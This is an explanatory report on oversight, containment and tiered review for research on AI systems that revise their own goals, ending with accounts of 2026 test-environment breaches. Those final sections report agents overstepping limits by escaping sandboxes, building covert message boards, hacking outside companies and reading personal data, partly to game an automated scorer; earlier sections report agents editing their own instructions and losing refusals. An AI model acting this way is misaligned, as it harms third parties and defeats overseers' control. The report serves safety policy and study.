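# Secure facilities and external safety oversight for high-risk AI research

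## What is open-ended goal revision, and why might research on it need special rules?

An AI system engages in open-ended goal revision when it repeatedly changes its own objectives and nobody has fixed in advance what they may become. Most AI systems instead work on a task set by a developer or user until they finish or fail. But researchers have built systems that rewrite their own instructions, memory, tools and program code, and some of these researchers think that machines that can keep making discoveries indefinitely will have to work without a fixed objective.

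One proposal would confine such research to secure facilities, open it to outside auditors, and require independent reviewers to approve each project's safety plan before it starts. As of December 2026, no known law or technical standard deals specifically with this kind of research, so anyone designing the rules has to borrow from AI companies' security practices, proposals for auditing those companies, and the regulation of dangerous-pathogen laboratories and nuclear plants.

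### Models, agents and test environments

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the original owner cannot take the copy back.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task and a list of actions it can take, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. The program carries out the action the model's output specifies, returns the result, and repeats, so the agent can take many actions towards an objective without a person directing each one. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents on separate virtual machines and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks.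 The virtual machines, with their attached networks and tools, formed a test environment, which is where developers intend a system to stay while they train or test it. Like many test environments, this one had openings by design, because the agents had email accounts.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, meaning the order in which steps happen. They describe self-change as a function that runs after every task. It uses the agent's current parts, a record of what the agent did, and the feedback it got to produce the parts for the next task. The designer sets the measure of success, and the function does not change it. Open-ended goal revision begins when the function can also change that measure or the statement of the objective.

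### Subgoals and written objectives

People use "revising goals" to mean several different things. The mildest is choosing new subgoals for a fixed aim. For example, an agent that has to set up an email account can list the intermediate steps and work through them. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, goes further. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model draws up Voyager's curriculum of tasks, and how the agent stores the skills it has verified for later use. However many subgoals an agent adds, each is worth keeping only if it serves the original aim. In practice, agents may not even set their own subgoals. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely planned ahead in this way and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told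 one of them to act autonomously.

An agent editing the text that states its objectives is a different case. OpenClaw, the open-source program behind those agents, connects a language model to messaging channels, a memory, tools and a scheduler. It keeps the agent's standing instructions in ordinary text files and inserts them into the model's input on every turn. One of these files, SOUL.md, holds the agent's "persona, tone, and behavioral boundaries", according to the appendix to *Agents of Chaos*. The agent can modify all of these files.

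*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. It relays a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job to append new behavioural instructions to its own SOUL.md, and that nobody noticed the resulting drift in its behaviour for two weeks. The story is second-hand, from a post by an outfit called CrewClaw, and includes neither the wording of the instructions nor any account of harm, so it is poor evidence of danger. It is somewhat better evidence that such changes can go unnoticed, because the instructions were in a plain text file that the owner could have opened at any time.

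*I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account from Hugging Face, describes a milder case. Most of that agent's SOUL.md was still the stock version, with a short added section on things the agent had learned. The user found the addition by checking the file. According to Sheth and colleagues, some OpenClaw add-ons now give agents standing authority to change their configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

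Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its stated objective stays the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and save summaries of the strategies it had used, without attacking the agent or retraining its model. They then sent it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the memory but only 54.4% with it, and the share of attempts that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

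In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand so that certain actions appeared to have earned good feedback. Leading models of 2025 then repeated the rewarded action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the histories were hand-written, the 60% figure measures susceptibility, not the rate of failure in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar build-up in tools, where an agent that adds to its own toolbox over time may keep calling an early, flawed tool in increasingly sensitive settings.

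### Self-written code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites its own program code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so the researchers tested changes instead.

A run starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature, and writes it into its own code. The program tests the resulting offspring on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code. Mediocre versions stay in the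 archive because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one. The best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included finer editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and also when only the latest agent was kept.

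The researchers ran everything in isolated sandboxes, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They confined the rewriting to the agent's own Python code, monitored the changes, and kept a record of every version so that they could trace a fault and undo it. They did not use the resulting agents in real software projects, and they found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warned, however, that if a benchmark does not measure safety, the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next.

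In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model weights, the procedure for choosing parents, and the aim of scoring well on the benchmark never changed. The agents changed how they worked on the problems but had no way to change what counted as success, so the system did not revise its goals under the definition above.

Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a job. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure that generates the improvements editable, which the earlier system had kept fixed, and obtained gains in reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots as well as in coding. The tasks, evaluation and model weights stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* also notes that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify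 its evaluation, and the 2025 paper had already suggested letting the tasks evolve along with the agent, to free it from a single objective. Neither team tried these changes in its main experiments. These systems stop short of open-ended goal revision largely because of a decision about which files the agents may edit.

### Further training

Training changes a system's weights, which can change its aims without the change appearing in any text file. The documented cases mostly involve the loss of old restraints rather than the gain of new aims. In a method called Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them, and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues trained two small models this way for 200 steps and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards during training. They also tested SEAgent,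 a computer-using agent that plans its own training around its recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites, though nobody had asked for either change.

An objective can also drift while its wording and its place in the system stay the same. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, calls this representation drift. For example, a system ordered to protect pets might come to classify cows as pets as it learns. The paper distinguishes this from motivation drift, where the preferences themselves change, and from a system deliberately editing its preferences or its picture of the world. It concludes that hard-wiring a goal prevents motivation drift but leaves the goal open to reinterpretation, and that other remedies also trade one risk for another.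 A rule that locked the file containing an agent's objectives would therefore address only part of the problem.

Choosing subgoals does not count as open-ended goal revision, but editing written objectives does if the agent is allowed to change the whole statement repeatedly. OpenClaw's design allows this, though the reported edits were additions. Rewriting code counts only if the code includes the objective or the scoring. Further training counts if the system itself keeps choosing what its training will reward. Absolute Zero does not quite qualify, because the model invents the tasks but the developers decide what counts as success.

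### Open-ended outputs and open-ended goals

The word "open-ended" has another established meaning in AI research that is easy to confuse with this one. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if the series of artifacts it produces, such as designs or game strategies, is both novel and learnable to an observer. The series is novel if, no matter when the observer stops learning, some later artifact will be harder to predict than those before it. It is learnable if seeing more of the series helps the observer predict the rest better.

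A television showing random static fails the first test because the observer soon learns all there is to learn about it. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second test, because what the observer learned from earlier channels doesn't help with the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn the design principles.

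This definition does not refer to the system's objective. One of the paper's main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but its aim was always to win at Go.

A system can also change its goals without limit and not be open-ended in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. An agent that swapped its objective for an arbitrary new one every day would be an example, much like the television whose channel keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat. They adopt the Hughes definition, under which AlphaGo qualifies, but then describe open-ended systems as having no fixed objective. Their worries apply best to systems that fit the second description.

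### The argument for special rules

The case for treating this research differently has four premises.

1. Approval of a research project rests on tests of the system as it was at the time of testing.
2. A system that revises its own goals goes on changing after the tests, possibly in the very respects that the tests measured.
3. Some of the possible changes could cause harm outside the laboratory.
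4. Some of that harm could be irreversible.

If all four premises hold, the ordinary way of handling software faults, which is to run the software, watch it and repair it, would fail in the cases that matter most. Few people would dispute the premise about approval. The premise about change has decent experimental support. The coding agent whose refusals fell by almost half would have passed a safety test before its three rounds of work and failed the same test afterward, so a safety finding can stop being valid once the system changes.

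An AI system can cause harm outside the laboratory only if it is capable enough and has a way out. Sheth and colleagues cite one small example, in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. The 2026 failures of AI test environments make it less hypothetical that a system could get out.

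The premise that the harm would be irreversible has the least support. A deleted inbox may be gone for good, but that is a small loss. Special rules would be justified by larger harms, such as stolen model weights or copies of an agent running on machines that nobody can find. None of the experiments with self-changing systems described above produced anything like that. Sheth and colleagues direct their concern at deployment in settings where failures could be "severe or irreversible", and a sceptic can fairly reply that a frozen model improving its own editing tools in a sandbox is far from such a setting. The argument therefore applies only to projects in which the model is capable enough to do serious damage and the revision could change it in ways its testers never examined.

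### Containment, audit access and independent review

Containment means keeping a system, its copies and its effects inside the test environment. It is especially useful because it can work even when researchers don't know what the system's objectives have become. A secure facility is a site with buildings, computers, networks, staff and procedures for containing the system and guarding against theft, since anyone who stole the weights could run the same system without containment.

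Audit access covers what outside auditors may see, run and ask, and on what terms. It lets someone other than the developer check that the containment is real and that the system still resembles the approved one. A system's answers may be enough for some questions, but others may require white-box access to the model's internals, such as its weights and internal activity. Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. They also point out that open-ended runs are very hard to reproduce, which implies that an auditor will depend on records the developer made during the run, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of versions.

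In an independent review, people who neither run the project nor gain from its approval decide whether it may start. They judge its safety protocol, which is the written plan for what the system may do, how staff contain and monitor it, and when they stop it. A developer might support the plan with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Because the system will change, approval would need to expire on a set date or when any of a list of changes occurs. The project would then need re-approval, a new decision that it may continue.

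Existing ethics review by institutional review boards covers only research on people. Zhang and colleagues noted that their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine did not require a board's approval because it involved no human subjects.

### An example project

A hypothetical project can be used to test the requirements. A company wants to know whether agents that choose their own aims make more discoveries than agents with a set task. It runs 200 copies of a capable agent for 60 days. About once a day, each copy may rewrite its own objectives, memory and tools. The company has set no limit on what the objectives may become, so this is fully open-ended goal revision. Because the company does not plan to release the agents, the project is internal use, meaning a company's use of an AI system within its own organization. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not cover it.

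The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and measured each against a fixed benchmark. The example project would produce about 200 revised agents a day, 12,000 in all, with no benchmark to measure them against. If a person needed ten minutes to read each revision, a day's output would take more than 33 hours, so four people working full time, including weekends, could not keep up.

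## Which research projects would the rules cover?

To decide which projects the rules cover, regulators need triggers, which are features of a project that they can check before work starts. Five candidates are the model's measured capabilities, the computing power the project uses, how much of itself the system may rewrite, the tools and connections it has, and the number of copies of the system. Covering every AI system that can change itself would be too broad, because it would include any assistant that saves notes about its user, and a rule limited to systems that have already done harm would come too late.

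### Capabilities and computing power

Developers measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, and comparing the results with a threshold. Capability has the closest link to possible harm, because a weak model can do little damage even if it rewrites itself often.

Developers can misjudge a project's risk. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing that OpenAI was not monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every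 run in which a model used tools. If a legal trigger relied on the developer's own estimate of risk, the rules could miss a dangerous project for the same reason.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies commonly promise tests that do not underestimate a model. Keeping that promise is getting harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists limitations including the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they change suddenly as they grow.

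Rules triggered by a system's capability could miss systems that change themselves, because the agent at the end of a run may be more capable than the one the developer tested, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such rules would also cover harmless work, such as using a frozen copy of a powerful model to summarise research papers.

Computing power is easier to measure. Developers count it in arithmetic operations, and a common estimate for training a language model is

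operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could check the figure against records of how many chips the developer used and for how long. Some laws already use thresholds of this kind, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, depends on them. OpenAI's own scheme for managing severe risks does not.

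A compute threshold is hard to set for research on goal revision because a project can start from a model that is already trained. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Suppose the example project's 200 agents each processed 10 million tokens a day for 60 days, using the 100-billion-weight model above. They would use 2.4 × 10²² operations, or 0.4% of the number used to train the model. A threshold low enough to cover the project would also cover a lot of routine AI use.

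Computing power may work better as a trigger for new tests. Under a 2024 change to its policy, Anthropic was to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains from better algorithms as well as computing power, or once six months' worth of improvements made after the main training had accumulated.

### Self-rewriting, tools and copies

Staff can measure how much of itself a system may rewrite by listing the parts it has permission to change: memory, standing instructions, tools, program code, objective, scoring and weights. They can do this before the first run, without testing the model. As of December 2026, no known company policy uses self-rewriting as a trigger. The nearest provision is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires the company's regular risk reports to cover any unreleased model it uses for large-scale, fully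 autonomous research.

A trigger based on a list of permissions would miss cases where an objective stays the same but its meaning drifts, and it could understate the effect of saved notes. It would also miss dangerous projects in which nothing rewrites itself, such as a test of a frozen model with strong hacking skills. But it would cover a student's toy program that rewrites its own scoring rule on a laptop.

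An inventory of tools and connections would record whether the system can run code, reach the internet, send messages or use staff passwords. OpenAI's monitoring rules now depend on both tool access and capability. For any model at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. On August 7, 2026, it extended the monitoring to every use of its Astra model with tools, because it had concluded that Astra might have critical hacking ability. Anthropic's comparable threshold, for what it calls high-stakes sabotage opportunities, depends on a system's skills, how heavily people rely on it and which sensitive assets it can reach.

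However, an inventory lists only the connections that staff know about, so it would miss an opening created by a software flaw, which a capable model might find. If the inventory were the only test, the rules would also cover every AI office assistant that can send email.

Copies of an AI agent are easy to count if they all run on the developer's machines, because the software that starts them can keep a log. A trigger set at 100 copies would miss a single capable agent and any copies on outside machines, which would be the most worrying. It would also needlessly cover a company running thousands of separate customer-service agents. The number of copies matters mostly because it limits how well staff can supervise them, as in the example project, so a better measure would compare the number of changes per day with the number staff can review.

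A system's ability to copy itself is separate from the number of copies that researchers start. Under Anthropic's first policy, a system that could replicate and adapt without human help would automatically require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards, and made the ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests instead.

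None of these triggers works well alone. A system's capability largely determines how much harm it could do, while its permissions, connections and number of copies affect how likely a particular project is to cause that harm. Biosafety rules already combine both kinds of information.

### How biosafety levels work

Laboratories that handle microorganisms work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate risk. Level 3 is for organisms that can spread through the air and may kill. Level 4 is for organisms that can spread through the air and cause life-threatening disease with no known treatment.

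In the United States, biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish with the National Institutes of Health. Its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

The biosafety level depends on the planned procedures as well as the organism. Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches its staff to assess the organism first and set an initial level. They then identify the hazards of the planned procedures and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Next, they choose the final level and any extra precautions, and check the skills of the staff and the condition of the safety equipment. Finally, they review the plan with knowledgeable people, who at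 many institutions include a biosafety committee. Stony Brook University also tells its researchers to revisit the assessment regularly.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses Ebola to illustrate why the procedure matters. According to its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a vial of blood containing the virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. When WHO published the manual, it also pointed out that people use rapid COVID-19 tests outside any laboratory, while scientists who isolate the live virus work under heightened controls.

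The level staff choose determines the working practices, equipment and building they must use. *High-level biocontainment laboratories* (Zoppè, 2022) describes these requirements. At Level 2, staff wear gloves and handle cultures in filtered cabinets. Level 3 adds double doors that cannot both open at once, air pressure that draws air inwards if there is a breach, and detailed logs of materials and people. Level 4 adds suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, two sets of filters on outgoing air, constant camera monitoring and a ban on working alone. The article is an opinion piece that one of its two reviewers did not approve, but its account of the levels follows the CDC manual.

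The measures depend on one another, so a laboratory cannot make up for a missing airlock by writing better instructions. Likewise, a sealed room does little good if untrained staff carry samples out of it.

WHO has since moved away from the four numbered levels because readers took them to mean that each class of organism had its own class of laboratory. Its current manual sets core requirements for every laboratory and adds heightened controls or maximum containment where a risk assessment shows they are needed, as ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains.

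### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The two-part assessment used in biological research is also well suited to AI, with the model assessed in place of the organism and the experiment in place of the laboratory procedure. An AI project could also be assigned a safety level before it starts, which would set the requirements for its practices, computers and building together.

Researchers can also reduce risk by studying a safer substitute. Zoppè notes that scientists can study dangerous pathogens at Level 2 by using versions altered so that they do not cause disease. In the same way, a university could study goal revision with a small model that has no serious hacking ability. The results might not hold for stronger models, but the team could work out its methods and monitoring at low risk.

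One difference between viruses and AI models is how they get out and multiply. A virus needs a host to multiply, and something has to carry it out of the building. A network connection could carry out a full copy of a model, which could then run on any suitable computer. Sealing the room therefore does little if the data connection stays open.

A virus escapes by accident, through a torn glove or a failed filter, whereas an AI agent can look for a way out and try one exit after another. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeded would be about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but failure rates based on accidents will still overstate how safe a barrier is against a system that searches for a way out.

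The least convenient difference is that AI developers know less about the risks beforehand. Biologists usually have a record of how an organism affects people, and the CDC manual includes assessments of individual organisms. AI developers learn what a model can do by testing it, sometimes after they have begun to use it. The closest biological comparison is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new properties and cannot be sure of the result. When data are missing, biosafety practice is to choose stricter precautions than may prove necessary. For AI, this would mean treating a dangerous capability as present until the developer has good evidence against it.

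### How AI companies borrowed the levels

Anthropic took up the idea in September 2023 with its AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels. By late 2024 its policy required ASL-2 safeguards for existing models and ASL-3 for higher-risk capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or doing AI research autonomously, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The level depended mainly on what the model could do, whereas a biosafety assessment considers the planned experiment as well as the organism.

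Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version built on the levels. In February 2026 the company stopped defining them for future models, having found a specific list of controls "overly rigid", and kept the labels only for safeguards already in place. The new policy set four thresholds:

- significant help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- significant help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19;
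- opportunities for high-stakes sabotage;
- automated research in key fields, which the company took to begin when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy describes the safety argument that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic has since revised the thresholds for research and for new weapons. The current version, 3.4, has been in force since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

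OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra became the first model to reach Critical in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

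OpenAI is now rewriting the framework and paying more attention to the stage of work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards under research, internal use and release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

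These schemes are hard to turn into legal triggers because much of their wording is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the policy relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice, and they predate the 2026 revisions.

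Anthropic's concern about rigidity is reasonable, because nobody can list the right controls for a model that does not exist yet. But an inspector can check a list of controls, while the reliability of a safety argument depends on the judgment of the person reviewing it. A tiered scheme could use both, with fixed minimum controls at every tier and a safety case for the most dangerous work.

### An illustrative scheme of four tiers

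This illustrative scheme would cover research, including a company's internal tests, in which a system can make lasting changes to its own objectives, scoring, code or weights. Editable memory alone would not bring a project under the rules.

Reviewers would first grade the model, together with any tools it might acquire during the run. A low-grade model could not do serious harm even with full internet access. A moderate-grade model can carry out long computer tasks, but there is good evidence that it could not break into well-protected systems or cause damage on a similar scale. A model is high-grade if it could do either, or if its developer cannot rule that out. Reviewers would then look at what the project allows the system to change.

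| Model grade | People fix the objective and scoring | System may rewrite its objective or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Moderate | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| High | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

A project with a moderate- or high-grade model would move up one tier, to a maximum of Tier 4, if the system could reach the open internet or outside accounts, or if it changed itself faster than staff could review the changes. Computing power would only be a reason to regrade the model.

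The minimum requirements would be as follows.

1. In Tier 1, the team writes a short assessment and keeps it on file.
2. In Tier 2, the team also uses an isolated test environment and saves every version of the system. Someone at the institution who is outside the team approves the safety protocol.
3. In Tier 3, the work takes place in a secure facility. The developer submits a safety case, independent reviewers approve the project before it starts, outside auditors have access, and listed changes require re-approval.
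4. In Tier 4, reviewers also approve each outside connection separately. The facility protects the weights against well-funded attackers, staff monitor the run continuously and can stop it, and each approval lasts only a short time.

### Four test cases

Some projects use evolutionary search to breed simple programs that compete for space or food in a simulated world. Such a project belongs in Tier 1, even if there are millions of copies of the programs and the researchers set no objective beyond survival, because they have no model of anything outside the simulation. That classification is debatable if a language model writes the programs, as in some newer systems. Reviewers should then grade the language model, and the project could belong in Tier 2 or higher.

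A consumer assistant with editable memory would fall outside the scheme if its objectives, code and weights were locked. This is probably the most debatable of the four verdicts, given how much saved notes weakened a coding agent's refusals in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. But if editable memory were enough to bring an assistant under the rules, they would cover a large share of ordinary AI products, and secure facilities make no sense for something people use at home. An assistant like OpenClaw, which can edit its own standing instructions, is a harder case. Private use would still fall outside the scheme because it is not research, but a company testing such an assistant before release would be covered.

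A university project on self-rewriting coding agents, built like the Darwin Gödel Machine, would start in Tier 2 if it used a moderate-grade model. People would set the scoring, and one person could review the new agents, since 80 in two weeks is about six a day. If the agents reached a rented model through a single restricted connection, reviewers could reasonably decide that this was not open internet access. The project would move to Tier 3 if it switched to a high-grade model, even without changing the university's own code, or if it let the agents edit the scoring. Few universities are likely to have a secure facility, so some would have to use someone else's or keep to weaker models.

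The example project would be in Tier 4. It would start there with a high-grade model, or start in Tier 3 with a moderate-grade model and move up because 200 revisions a day are too many to review. The company could object that automated tools can do most of the reading, but reviewers would need evidence that those tools reliably detect changes in goals before lowering the tier.

The company could also run only 20 copies. At ten minutes per revision, one person could read a day's output in less than three and a half hours, and a moderate-grade project with no outside connections would return to Tier 3. This would reduce risk unless the company ran ten such projects side by side, so the scheme would have to count related projects as one.

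## What went wrong in AI test environments in 2026?

Safety tiers are of little use if a system can leave its test environment. In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the computers of outside organisations during tests of their hacking skill. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of these intrusions.

In a typical test of this kind, an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The developers ran the tests without the safeguards that block hacking in their released products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. That left the test environment as the main barrier between the agents and outside computers.

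### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in a separate compartment with no direct internet connection, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, the early signs of trouble came during training in May. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it required online documents the agent could not open. The agent kept working and tried, without success, to reach the internet through the package service.

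Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it didn't have. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, and the service became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

On June 26, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued until their traffic overloaded the service on July 4. Responders then discovered how much control the agents had, took the service offline and blocked the route they had used. OpenAI rebuilt the service and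 restarted the hacking tests on July 7, when the managers responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant.

Agents reached the internet again on July 8 through a different flaw and set up a new message board the same day. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on parts of its live systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face's analysts counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

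Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network led to a new investigation. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

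Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that 1,200 agents used the July message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning with the help of other AI agents, think most had a different goal. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method, and they broke into another company to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

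### Anthropic's review and the incident it missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. By the next day, it had found three incidents involving six runs. It published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30.

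All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's work as running controlled simulations to assess models before public release. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

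Anthropic considers an intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7 the most damaging. In four runs, the model attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model's practice target had shut down on schedule. The model searched for the target elsewhere, broke into an outside company's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real business. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

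The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) overlooked a set of them. Staff found these in August while collecting material for outside investigators. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own practice target and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried seven more times to give up, but it also kept looking for the flag, entered an outside party's system and read one person's personal information.

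Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious. The January incident and the other three each occurred in an environment built by the same partner.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had blamed operational mistakes more than the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. By September it thought some of this reasoning was biased. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence that way at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had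 been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

### The three organisations reached by Google's model

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares all three companies' incidents, relying on reports by Reuters and The Guardian for Google's. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests run by Irregular, in an environment that was supposed to be closed but had an internet connection. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, though only after it had got in, and that the organisations had been told. It did not announce the incidents at first because it judged the organisations had suffered no damage.

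Google has not published a technical report, and the news reports do not identify the organisations, the version of the model, the data it reached or how long it had access. Outsiders therefore cannot check why the model stopped, or whether it stopped as promptly as Google's statement suggests. Raftari treats the details as provisional.

### Organisational causes

The companies had different technical failures but made some of the same organisational mistakes. The simplest was to assume that a boundary existed without checking it. The Anthropic incidents are the best evidence for this, and the Google reports also suggest it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI had a working barrier, but the company fixed one hole and restarted the tests before establishing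 whether there were others. Raftari argues that staff should measure what a system can connect to before and during every run. After an incident, they should restart only once they have shown that they fixed the underlying cause as well as the latest flaw.

Shared services were a problem only in the OpenAI case. The package service connected otherwise separate compartments, and material that agents left there remained after their runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material from earlier agents and used it to regain administrator rights. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. A reviewer who assessed each run separately would have underestimated what the agents could do together.

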